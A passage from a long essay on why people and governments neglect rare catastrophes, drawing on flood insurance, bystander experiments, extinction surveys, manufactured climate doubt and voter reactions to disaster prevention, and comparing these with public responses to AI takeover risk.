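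The same rule is much less reassuring about the next 20 years. After n clear days, the probability that the next m days will all be clear is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so 20 clear years give only about an even chance of another 20. The rule ignores everything geologists know, so nobody should use it to predict an eruption. But it does show why someone who rightly feels safe about tomorrow may be wrong to feel as safe about the next two decades.

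People who use AI every day have read warnings about it but have seen it do no great harm. According to Hertwig and Wulff, experience often outweighs description when the two conflict, and a warning has more effect at the start than after a run of safe choices. This suggests that many users will discount warnings about AI, even though the warnings concern more powerful machines than the ones they have used. This prediction is tentative. Hertwig and Wulff say the experiments offer no guidance where people have neither experience of a risk nor a description of its probabilities, and the available probabilities for machine takeover are disputed.

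### Flood insurance after a flood

More homeowners buy flood insurance after a flood, but the effect fades. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, compared flood insurance purchases across the United States before and after 643 floods serious enough for the president to declare a disaster. In flooded communities, the share of homeowners with insurance rose to a peak about 9 per cent above its earlier level and then declined. After nine years Gallagher could no longer detect any effect.

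Prices do not explain this pattern, because the federal government sets them and does not charge a household more after a flood. New information does not explain it well either, since most communities already had decades of flood records. Some homeowners may have forgotten the flood, and others may have sold to people who never saw it. Insurance returned to its old level faster in communities with growing populations, which suggests that newcomers were part of the reason. Hertwig and Wulff cite a study of 1,300 settlements that found a similar pattern over a much longer period. People moved to safer ground after a major flood, but the second generation moved back towards the river.

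*Flood Underinsurance* (Amornsiripanitch, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 70 per cent of yearly flood losses to American single-family homes, or $17.1 billion, would be uninsured, and that 80 per cent of households at risk have too little cover. Some of those households may be sensible to decline it if they can afford the loss, since Gallagher notes that most homeowners pay 30 to 40 per cent more for flood insurance than the damage they can expect. But this does not explain why so many people buy insurance after a flood and later drop it.

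A disaster short of extinction may therefore make people take existential risk seriously, as Bostrom hopes, but only for a time. If concern about AI fades as concern about floods does, governments would have a few years after a serious accident to pass lasting measures.

### Large numbers and the end of humanity

Under the expected-loss rule, a disaster that kills a million people is a thousand times worse than one that kills a thousand. People's concern does not grow in proportion, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Respondents were also told that even the largest number was only about 2 per cent of the bird population, so they may reasonably have seen all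 three as small problems.

People also disagree about what would be lost if humanity went extinct. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked British participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked this group whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Only 23 per cent agreed with Parfit that the difference between the second and third was greater, which he believed because only extinction destroys the whole future.

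The share rose to 50 per cent when the question reminded people that survivors could recover and go on to a long future, and to 77 per cent when it said that this future would be extremely good. It also rose to 44 per cent when the catastrophe killed zebras, and to 47 per cent when it made people sterile instead of killing them. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long-term consequences. An American sample gave similar results, except that the effect of sterility was not statistically significant.

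The 77 per cent who disagreed with Parfit were not necessarily mistaken, because the first difference is four times the second if only deaths count. The experiment is more of a problem for anyone who hopes to win public support by appealing to future generations, since most people do not think of them unless prompted. Jones's main calculation avoids this problem by counting only people already alive.

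A belief that extinction is nearly impossible doesn't seem to be why people neglect it. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of 185 Americans and 143 Chinese people. The median estimate of the chance of extinction within a century was 5 per cent among the Americans and 15 per cent among the Chinese respondents. But the median American thought the chance would have to reach 30 per cent before preventing extinction should be society's highest priority, and the median Chinese respondent said 40 per cent. Another American sample ranked extinction sixth of eight issues, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

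Coleman and colleagues tried twice to change these priorities. In one experiment, some participants first considered a risk to a city of a million people, which was meant to make them notice how much larger the stakes of extinction are. The median probability of extinction at which they would make preventing it the top priority was 9.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for other participants. Yet when they had to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and other problems, they favoured preventing extinction no more than the others did. In the second experiment, some participants took a lesson of 10 to 15 minutes on multiplying probabilities by losses. The lesson did not change their priorities, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 per cent, compared with 12 per cent among people without the lesson.

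The rankings do not prove that people give extinction too little weight, because a danger can rank sixth and still get all the money that would help reduce it. The same Americans who wanted a 30 per cent probability of extinction before making it the top priority gave a median answer that the world should spend 11 per cent of its income on reducing extinction risks, while they believed it currently spent 2 per cent. This is some evidence that the public would accept more spending in principle, though nobody asked these people to pay for it.

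### Whether distance explains inaction

Many writers attribute slow action on climate change to psychological distance. In Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's theory, an event feels distant if it is far away in time or space, affects people unlike oneself, or seems unlikely to happen. People think about distant events more abstractly, which may make them less inclined to act. A flood in Bangladesh in 2080 would be distant for a Canadian in most of these ways. A machine takeover might be distant in time and seem unlikely, but it would affect the Canadian as much as anyone.

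In their review *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (2023), Anne van Valkengoed, Goda Perlaviciute and Linda Steg dispute this explanation. They argue that many people already see climate change as happening now and close to home, and that making it feel closer does not reliably make people act. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), a test of 11 messages in 63 countries, gives their view some support. A message meant to make climate change feel closer strengthened belief in it the most, but only by about 2 per cent. None of the 11 messages got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees.

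Distance could still matter more for AI than for climate change, because nobody can watch an AI takeover begin the way they can watch a heatwave. But if most people who feel that climate change is close still do little about it, making an AI catastrophe feel closer may not prompt much action either.

### Waiting for other people to react

People also judge danger by watching how others react. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then let smoke in through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke within six minutes. When a student sat with two actors told to ignore it, the figure fell to 10 per cent.

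Latané and Darley also put real participants together in groups of three, and somebody reported the smoke in only 38 per cent of the groups. If each participant had been as likely to report it as a student alone, somebody would have done so in 98 per cent of the groups, because the chance of all three failing to report it would have been 0.25³, or under 2 per cent. Students who did not report the smoke later said they had decided it was something harmless, such as steam or air-conditioning vapour.

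One explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately hold a view but think that most others do not. Each student was uneasy, tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, and saw only calm faces. Some may also have left it to somebody else to act, so the experiment does not isolate a single cause.

Surveys on climate change have found a similar misperception. Andre, Boneva and colleagues, in *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (2024), interviewed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. They found that 69 per cent would give 1 per cent of their income to fight climate change and 89 per cent wanted more political action. But on average, people guessed that only 43 per cent of their fellow citizens would give the money, according to Our World in Data. Carbon Brief's *Why global support for climate action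 is systematically underestimated* reports that a majority was willing to give in 114 of the countries, yet in 110 most people thought that only a minority was. In the United States, *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (2022) found that 66 per cent of people worried about climate change, while the average guess was 43 per cent.

Part of this gap may have nothing to do with climate change, because people tend to underestimate large percentages of any kind. That tendency would only move guesses towards 50 per cent, though, and the average guesses were below 50. A more serious doubt is whether the 69 per cent would really pay. Saying yes in an interview doesn't commit anyone to paying, and if many of them would refuse an actual bill, the guess of 43 per cent might be closer to the truth than it looks.

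Even where the misperception is real, correcting it may not change much. For *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (2025), Geiger, Köhler and colleagues surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries. On average, people underestimated how many of their compatriots thought humans were causing climate change, by between 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. Participants who were then told the true figures became at most slightly more willing to express their opinion, and no more willing to change how they lived or to make government action a higher priority. Polls on AI may contain a similar gap, but these results are a reason not to expect too much from publicising it.

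### The missing fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the smoke experiment to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. Yet people who would sit and watch the smoke will leave when the alarm rings. Yudkowsky argues that they leave because everyone knows the others have heard the alarm too, so nobody looks foolish by getting up.

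Yudkowsky argued that no signal will make concern about artificial general intelligence (machines with abilities as broad as a person's) respectable before it arrives. Even the people closest to a breakthrough may not see it coming. Wilbur Wright thought in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, but he and his brother flew two years later. In a passage quoted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), Yudkowsky concluded that if people wait for such a signal, they will "not act at all until after it's essentially over, in the average case".

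Todd's finding that most experts underestimated AI progress supports part of Yudkowsky's argument. But Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about whether people would act, since several governments have introduced some safety measures without waiting for general agreement that such machines are close. If-then commitments also try to create an alarm, though METR's disagreement with Anthropic suggests that people may dispute whether it has gone off.

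The comparison with the smoke experiment has another weakness. The actors' calm was no evidence about the smoke, because Latané and Darley had instructed them to stay calm. Outside the laboratory, people are sometimes calm because of something they know. AI researchers' lack of concern is a reason for others to worry less if the researchers have examined an argument for catastrophe and found it unconvincing, but not if they are calm only because their colleagues are.

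### Overreaction to vivid dangers

People can also overreact to a rare danger. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this led to about 1,500 additional road deaths over the following year. According to an American Economic Association article (2016) on Gallagher's flood research, people sometimes exaggerate very unlikely events and sometimes neglect them entirely, and media coverage strongly influences them. Gallagher found that homeowners in towns that had not flooded, but shared a television market with a flooded town, also bought more insurance. The increase was about a third as large as in the flooded towns, and it was the same whether or not the towns had similar flood histories. Some of these homeowners may have bought more insurance than they needed.

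The same country can react strongly to one danger and hardly at all to another. Hertwig and Wulff note that South Koreans responded quickly to Covid-19, probably because an outbreak of another coronavirus had frightened them in 2015, but carried on with breakfast after a North Korean missile test. North Korea had carried out 147 of these tests by March 2020, and none had led to war.

Vivid descriptions can have a similar effect without any experience. In one experiment that Hertwig and Wulff mention, people who imagined committing an armed robbery and being arrested then thought it more likely to happen. Machines turning on their makers are easy to imagine, and films have shown this for decades. We therefore cannot predict from psychology whether people will give an AI catastrophe too much weight or too little. Someone who has read many detailed scenarios may overestimate the danger, while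 someone who has used a chatbot every day for three years may underestimate it.

### Neglect as evidence

People are known to neglect rare disasters, but they neglect imaginary ones too, so neglect doesn't show that a disaster is probably real. Suppose someone gives a danger a 5 per cent chance of being real, and believes that people would ignore it 90 per cent of the time whether it was real or not. Learning that people ignore it should leave the estimate at 5 per cent. If people ignore imaginary dangers more often than real ones, say 95 per cent of the time compared with 80 per cent, the estimate should fall slightly, to about 4.2 per cent.

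These biases can weaken the argument that a danger cannot be serious because so few people are worried. A student who knows about the smoke experiment has less reason to be reassured when others in the room stay calm, but still has to find out whether the vent is letting in smoke or steam. Accusing worried people of bias doesn't settle whether the danger is real either, since a person may fear a machine takeover because of a film and still be right.

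## How doubt slowed action on climate change

Even people who judge risks sensibly may do nothing about a danger because they doubt that it is real or that now is the time to act. In the argument over climate change, this doubt had four sources. Some people were ignorant of the evidence. Others knew the evidence but were honestly uncertain because it left important questions open. Companies and campaigners who stood to lose from action deliberately spread more doubt than the science supported. And many people who accepted that the problem was real argued for dealing with it later.

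These sources of delay are hard to tell apart by listening to what people say. In 1990, a careful climate scientist and an oil company's press officer could both have said, correctly, that nobody knew exactly how clouds would respond to warming. They differed in what would change their minds. Information corrects ignorance and research reduces honest uncertainty, but neither does much to sway a press officer whose employer wants the question kept open, or a voter who accepts the science but thinks China should act first.

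### Six decades of warnings

Governments have had little excuse for ignorance since 1965. That year a panel led by the oceanographer Roger Revelle warned President Lyndon Johnson that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels might noticeably change the climate by 2000. In 1979 a group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by about 3 °C, with a probable range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which advises governments on the science, gave the same best estimate in 2021, with a narrower range.

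| Year | Event | Carbon dioxide in the air (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Revelle's panel reports to President Johnson | 320 |
| 1979 | Charney report | 337 |
| 1988 | James Hansen of NASA warns the US Senate; the United Nations sets up the IPCC | 352 |
| 1992 | Governments sign the climate convention in Rio and promise to prevent dangerous interference with the climate | 357 |
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol asks industrial countries to cut emissions to 5% below the 1990 level by 2012 | 364 |
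| 2015 | Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2 °C and to try for 1.5 °C | 401 |
| 2026 | Fossil fuel emissions dip slightly, but total emissions rise | 428 |

The last concentration comes from the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), and the earlier ones are yearly averages from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii. Before industrialisation, the concentration was about 278 parts per million. Almost three-quarters of the increase since then came after Revelle's report, and almost half came after governments signed the Rio convention.

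The Global Carbon Project expects fossil fuels to release 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026, 0.4 per cent less than in 2025. Part of the fall is probably temporary, because the conflict in Iran disrupted oil supplies. Deforestation and other changes in land use bring the total to 43.3 billion tonnes, up from 42.8 billion.

Copernicus, the European Union's climate service, estimates the chance that the average temperature in 2026 will be more than 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels at above 99 per cent (潘, *1.5摄氏度升温阈值99%被突破，厄尔尼诺还将推高全球气温*, 2026). It would be the second such year, after 2024. The Paris goal concerns the long-term average, so one or two hot years do not breach it. But the UN Environment Programme now considers a temporary breach "inevitable" after decades of insufficient action (Carbon Brief, *UNEP*, 2026). It expects 2.8 °C of warming by 2100 under current policies,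 or 2.6 °C if governments keep their pledges (Deccan Chronicle, *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges*, 2026).

Governments and companies have nevertheless slowed the growth in total emissions, from 1.7 per cent a year in the decade before last to 0.3 per cent a year in the past decade. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles are meeting two-thirds of the current growth in energy demand. But the slowdown came about half a century after Revelle's warning.

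### What ExxonMobil's scientists predicted

The best-known history of manufactured doubt is *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. It describes how a few American physicists who had risen to prominence during the Cold War, including Frederick Seitz and Fred Singer, spent several decades disputing the evidence on tobacco smoke, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. They had done little research on these subjects. Tobacco companies had developed the method in the 1950s, and an executive at one of them wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product." The companies could avoid regulation for as long as the safety of smoking seemed an open question, so they did not have to prove that smoking was safe.

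Oreskes and Conway think these physicists cared more about defending free markets than about money. If so, some of them probably believed what they said, which makes manufactured doubt harder to distinguish from honest doubt. The evidence that doubt was manufactured is stronger when a company's own scientists contradict its public statements.

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) made this comparison for Exxon, which became ExxonMobil in 1999. The study searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists, and found 16 temperature projections made between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them, usually with outside researchers, and had taken the other four from elsewhere.

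Ten of the 16 projections, or 63 per cent, matched the warming that followed, within the margin of error. A projection can miss because its physics is wrong or because people emit more or less than expected. When Supran and colleagues allowed for this difference in emissions, 12 of the 16 matched. When they instead counted each graph or table once, even if it showed several scenarios, 10 of 12 matched, or 83 per cent.

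A projection with a wide margin of error can pass this test too easily, so they also calculated a skill score. A perfect projection scores 100 per cent, and one no better than assuming no warming scores zero. The company's own models averaged 72 per cent on temperature, while the projections Hansen showed the Senate in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent.

In public, the company's leaders described the science as much less settled. Lee Raymond, the chief executive, wrote in 2000 that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions or justify drastic measures. In 2005 he talked on television about sunspots and the wobble of the Earth. His successor, Rex Tillerson, still said in 2013 that the main causes of climate change were uncertain.

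Nobody in 1982 could know that the projections would prove accurate, so it is easy to read too much into their accuracy. Exxon's scientists expected human-caused warming to become detectable between 1995 and 2005, so a statement in 2000 that nobody had yet confirmed it was close to their own view. But Raymond's claim that reasonable predictions were impossible contradicted two decades of the company's research, and by 2013 there was no comparable excuse. Two of the three researchers, Supran and Oreskes, have given expert advice in lawsuits against the industry, which is a reason to be careful with their account of the company's motives. However, anyone can repeat their comparison of projected and measured temperatures.

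Five of the 12 ExxonMobil documents with projections were published papers, so the company did not keep all of this research secret. Governments had equally good projections from independent scientists. If ExxonMobil delayed action, it did so mainly by influencing voters and politicians, and the accuracy of its projections does not show how much influence it had.

### Accepting the problem and postponing action

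Denial has lost ground with the American public. The share of Americans who believe that global warming is happening rose from about 57 per cent in 2010 to over 70 per cent in recent years, according to DeSmog's *Despite Trump Actions, the Most Dangerous Climate Argument Today Isn’t Denial*. Someone who accepts the warming can still oppose doing much about it, and Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020), in *Discourses of climate delay*, describe 12 arguments for this position. They sort them into four families:

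| Family | Typical arguments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect responsibility | Individuals should change their habits; other countries emit more; others will take advantage if we act | A British politician objects to closing smelters in a country with 1.8% of world emissions |
| Push non-transformative solutions | New technology will solve the problem; cleaner fossil fuels will help; our targets are already ambitious; measures should be voluntary | A British minister says that electric planes are on the horizon |
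| Emphasise the downsides | Climate policy hurts the poor; it threatens people's livelihoods; it must not go faster than public opinion | An oil industry representative warns of starvation if all fossil fuel use ended tomorrow |
| Surrender | Society cannot change that much; it is already too late | A newspaper article calls the necessary changes "scarcely imaginable" |

Lamb and colleagues accept that many of these arguments are partly true and that people may offer them in good faith. A carbon tax can hurt poor families, for example, and a critic who proposes giving the revenue back to those families is improving the policy. Raising the same objection to every policy without ever suggesting an alternative delays action. Lamb and Mattila (2025), in *Intent in climate delay discourses*, suggest judging intent by a speaker's interests, behaviour and track record. By that standard, objections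 from a power company warrant more suspicion. *State-level climate obstruction and discourses of climate delay* (2025) found that, in hearings on two Arizona bills, electricity and gas companies and their allies most often stressed the harm that climate policy would do.

People who want strong action on climate change can also delay it. *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay* (Stern, 2020) gives the example of campaigners who insist on transforming society and reject smaller steps. A campaigner who opposes a modest carbon price because it is too low may end up with no carbon price.

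The list of 12 came mostly from its authors' own observations, so it could not show how common the arguments were. *Beyond denial* (Rhodes and Kulin, 2026) surveyed 1,580 Americans using 48 statements based on the list. Most of the beliefs were widespread, but the most common were not the ones most closely linked to opposition to climate policy. Only about a third of respondents agreed with shifting responsibility to other countries, but those who did were much less likely to support climate policy. The majority who thought technology would play a central part in solving the problem were more likely than others to support climate policy, as were people who stressed individual responsibility.

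At least two of the 12 arguments may therefore do little to delay action among the American public. The survey cannot show that the others cause opposition, because people may oppose a policy for another reason and use the argument afterwards. Someone who dislikes new taxes, for example, may oppose a climate policy first and then bring up China. The survey took place in May 2024, before the change of government in Washington, and attitudes may have shifted since.

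### How much of the delay did doubt cause?

If manufactured doubt was the main cause of delay, countries with less of it should have acted much sooner, and some did. Finland introduced a carbon tax in 1990 and Sweden in 1991. Only a few British members of parliament voted against the Climate Change Act of 2008. The European Union has cut its emissions by more than a third since 1990, while the United States, where organised denial was strongest, has cut its own by much less.

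This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of doubt. A country with large coal and oil industries has more people with a reason to spread doubt, but it also has more people who would vote against emission cuts even without that doubt. European emissions fell partly because factories closed in the former communist countries and because Britain switched from coal to North Sea gas. Accepting the science also did not always lead to large sacrifices. Norway has taxed carbon since 1991 and remains a major exporter of oil and gas. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries from cuts. Many of those senators accepted the science but feared that other countries would benefit at America's expense.

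According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, the main obstacle to climate action was the size of the task. Fossil fuels supplied about 90 per cent of the world's primary energy in 1990 and still supply 87 per cent. Diplomats modelled the climate treaties on agreements about chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but industry used those chemicals in small amounts and could often replace them easily. Most people surveyed accept the science and support climate policies in general, but are not willing to pay much for them.

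Experiments can test the narrower question of whether messages of doubt change what people believe. Sander van der Linden and colleagues did this with about 2,000 Americans in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017). Some participants read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming, and their estimates of the agreement rose by about 20 percentage points. Others saw a misleading petition in which thousands of supposed scientists disputed that people are causing global warming, and their estimates fell by about 9 points. Among participants who saw both, the two messages almost cancelled out. When the researchers also warned people in detail about the petition, about two-thirds of the 20-point rise remained.

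So even a crude message of doubt can undo the effect of an accurate one. It is less clear whether this changes policy. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) gave a similar message about scientific agreement to part of a sample of more than 10,000 people. The message corrected many people's estimates of how much scientists agree, but it made them only slightly more likely to believe in climate change or worry about it, and it did not directly increase support for public action.

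These experiments measured the effect of a single message on ordinary people. A thirty-year campaign may have had a larger effect, particularly if it gave politicians an excuse to vote as their donors wanted. Manufactured doubt probably delayed action in the United States by years, and delayed it somewhat in other countries because they were reluctant to act without the United States. But countries with little denial have also moved slowly, so removing the doubt would not have been enough to bring rapid cuts in emissions.

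### Why uncertainty can strengthen the case for action

Raymond treated uncertainty as a reason to wait. The economics often points the other way, because the damage from warming probably grows faster than the warming itself. Suppose the damage equals the square of the warming. If everyone knows that the planet will warm by 3 °C, the damage is 3², or 9. If there is an even chance of 1.5 °C or 4.5 °C, the ends of Charney's range, the average warming is still 3 °C, but the average damage is

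(1.5² + 4.5²) ÷ 2 = (2.25 + 20.25) ÷ 2 = 11.25.

The uncertainty raises the expected damage by a quarter, because the bad case adds far more damage, compared with 3 °C of warming, than the good case avoids.

A measure that lowers warming by a tenth, whatever the warming turns out to be, removes 19 per cent of the damage, because damage rises with the square of warming and 0.9² is 0.81. The measure is worth 1.71 if the warming is certain and about 2.14 if it is uncertain. Cutting emissions works roughly like this, because each tonne avoided prevents more warming if the climate is more sensitive. Uncertainty does not add to the value of a measure that lowers the temperature by a fixed amount. Lowering it by half a degree, for example, is worth 2.75 in both cases.

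The result also depends on how damage rises with warming. If damage rises in proportion to warming, uncertainty makes no difference, and if it levels off at high temperatures, uncertainty lowers the expected loss. The result assumes too that uncertainty leaves the average warming unchanged, but people who stressed doubt often suggested that there might be no serious warming at all, which lowers the average. An even chance of 0 °C or 3 °C gives an expected damage of 4.5, half the damage of a certain 3 °C. Somebody who believes the chances are even still has half as much reason to act as somebody who is sure of 3 °C.

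An essay in *Asterisk* argues that environmentalists used to treat uncertain risk as a reason to act, and should never have stopped. William Nordhaus called one of his books *The Climate Casino* because he thought the risk was enough to justify hedging. According to the essay, after the book *Merchants of Doubt* came out, campaigners began to treat talk of uncertainty as a form of denial and to exaggerate how certain things were.

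It gives several examples. Scientists often presented RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions, as the path the world was already on, although it assumed that coal use per person would rise sixfold by 2100. Newspapers turned the 1.5 °C goal, which diplomats had chosen, into a deadline for avoiding catastrophe. Researchers reported that climate change had made an Indian heatwave 30 times as likely. It had made the heatwave about one degree hotter. Both figures can be right, because on a bell curve, a heatwave three standard deviations above normal becomes about 17 times as likely if the average shifts by one standard deviation. But a reader who sees only that the heatwave became 30 times as likely may imagine a far larger change in temperature.

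The criticism of RCP8.5 is fair, since it projects more than 4 °C of warming by 2100, well above the 2.8 °C that the UN now expects under current policies. It is harder to show that exaggeration did harm. The essay cites falling trust in climate scientists and the low priority that voters give the climate, but it also notes that trust in most institutions has fallen. It also says the 1.5 °C target encouraged President Joe Biden's large investments in clean energy, so stressing certainty may have produced some action as well as some distrust.

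### Is doubt about AI similar?

Yampolskiy thinks AI developers have the same conflict of interest as tobacco and oil companies. People whose salaries, reputations and shares depend on AI will find it hard to accept that their product may be unsafe, and may fear that any concession will lead to regulation or a ban. He defines denial of AI risk as unwarranted doubt that contradicts a scientific consensus.

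That definition fits climate change much better than AI. The consensus Yampolskiy means is mainly among AI safety researchers, and few people choose that career unless they already think the danger is serious. Yampolskiy discounts the views of other AI researchers, arguing that an expert on cement need not know where to put a building's emergency exits. This is reasonable for technical questions about safety, but counting only safety researchers almost guarantees agreement. Among AI researchers more broadly, the 2023 survey found too many worried people to dismiss as a fringe, but far less agreement than there is among climate scientists that people are warming the planet.

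Baum (2018), in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, distinguishes intellectual scepticism, which aims at understanding, from politicised scepticism, which has some other aim, such as avoiding regulation. Baum found little politicised scepticism at the time. Nobody was paying for large advertising campaigns to spread it, and only two of 45 projects to build artificial general intelligence dismissed its risks. But Baum saw possible motives for it. Technology executives had an interest in making software seem harmless. Some academics remembered governments cutting their funding after earlier predictions about AI failed, and did not want their field to make grand claims again.

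If companies tried to manufacture doubt about AI, Baum expects that it would work especially well. Many of the people who understand the technology best are also building it, which gives them a conflict of interest. There is also no simple theory of intelligence comparable to the physics behind climate science, which can be demonstrated in a laboratory. Some AI companies also run the search engines and social networks where people look for information. Companies might instead stress the danger, to look responsible and avoid regulation. Their public statements are therefore weak evidence that the risk is either high or low.

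Researchers at AI companies, such as Christiano at Anthropic, have so far warned openly about human extinction, whereas ExxonMobil's leaders expressed much less concern in public than its scientists did in private. Outsiders still cannot fully compare what AI companies know with what they publish, because much of the evidence is private. Supran and colleagues could make that comparison for ExxonMobil only because its internal documents became public, decades after scientists wrote the earliest of them.

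Much of the present doubt about AI also looks like honest disagreement. The concerned and sceptical forecasters in the adversarial collaboration tried to understand each other's reasons and still ended far apart, which is hard to explain by lobbying. In a 2023 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a sceptic argued that AI was one more step in the long spread of mathematics and data through society, and that its celebrated discoveries depended on scientists who had recast problems to suit the machines. That argument could be tested against later events, and AI-generated solutions to famous open problems have since made it much weaker. An honest sceptic would now revise it. ExxonMobil's leaders, by contrast, were still stressing uncertainty about the causes of warming after three decades in which the planet had warmed much as their scientists expected.

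People can argue for delaying action without doubting the danger, and such arguments are already familiar in debates about AI. A developer who says that a rival country will build the machines anyway is redirecting responsibility, and one who expects AI to solve the problem of controlling AI is relying on future technology. Vinge's claim that competition would keep the work going even if every government were terrified belongs in the surrender category, although Vinge took the danger very seriously. As with climate change, any of these arguments might be correct, and it would be a mistake to reject one merely because it suits people who want to avoid regulation.

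Honest uncertainty does not strengthen the case for action on AI in quite the way it does for climate change. In the squared-damage example, uncertainty raises the expected loss because each further degree of warming does more harm than the last. Extinction either happens or does not, so the expected loss rises in direct proportion to the probability, and uncertainty about that probability neither raises nor lowers it. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be zero or 10 per cent should expect the same loss as someone who is sure it is 5 per cent.

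## Why governments delay after a danger is accepted

After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees and planned to finish in 1978. Although everyone involved knew that hurricanes hit New Orleans, the completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was still incomplete when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005.

Political inertia is the tendency of governments to keep existing policies even when they accept that a danger is real. Unlike doubt, it changes little when evidence about the danger improves. Researchers have proposed several causes, some with much stronger evidence than others.

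### Whether voters reward prevention

The best-known evidence that voters are to blame comes from Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). They combined results from five US presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004, with records of disaster damage and federal spending in about 3,000 counties. They classed spending after a disaster, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, as relief, and spending beforehand, such as on flood control or earthquake planning, as preparedness. They then estimated how the president's party fared in a county when either kind of spending rose, allowing for the county's usual voting and the national mood that year.

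Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, and the data rule out an effect as large as that of relief. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

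Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness saves about $15. When a county's preparedness spending over two election cycles rose by 1 per cent, its damage in the next cycle fell by about 0.105 per cent. National damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so a 1 per cent rise in preparedness spending nationwide would cost $6.7 million and save $49.4 million, or $7.37 per dollar, in a single cycle. Levees keep working in later cycles, and adding those savings, after allowing for wear and discounting them to present value, brings the total to about $15.

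Given the margin of error on the 0.105 per cent, the total saved for every dollar spent could be anywhere from about $3 to $27. The $15 is also an average, so if governments fund the best projects first, the next project will save less. But even $3 would be a good return, and voters gave presidents no reason to seek it.

Voters rewarded the president's party only for relief paid to individuals, not for relief spent on shared purposes such as clearing debris. This may explain much of the result for preparedness, because only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending went to individuals.

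Studies elsewhere have had mixed results. *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (Morvan and Paty, 2024) examined French towns where the mayor sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. Prevention plans reduced disaster damage to town budgets but won the mayors no votes. After California stopped insurers from dropping homeowners in areas exposed to wildfire, *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* found no average gain for incumbents, though they gained a little where few people had previously lost cover. In Mexico City, however, *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy* (Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez, 2025) found that neighbourhoods that received help with water shortages gave more support to the party that ran the programme. Households could notice that help, whereas people in a town that escapes a flood may not realise that a levee protected them.

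*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) argues that voters do care about prevention. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 per cent wanted the opposite. Respondents also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Voters also tend to approve prevention when they decide on it directly. Between 1990 and 2022 they passed 82 per cent of the 11 state referendums devoted to it, compared with about 75 per cent of similar referendums on all subjects, though with so few cases the comparison is rough.

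Both sets of findings can be right if voters like prevention but rarely hear about it. The survey told respondents what the governor had spent. Real voters see relief workers on the news after a storm, but they probably hear nothing about a drain the city widened four years earlier. The survey may also overstate voters' support for prevention, since respondents did not have to pay the higher taxes.

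Politicians may misjudge the public too. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, found that the public was as interested in preparedness as in relief, while state legislators believed their constituents cared more about relief. Short, one of the researchers behind the 2021 survey, says in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that officials should feel "emboldened" to spend more on prevention. If politicians are misjudging the public, some of the delay comes from a mistake that better polling could correct.

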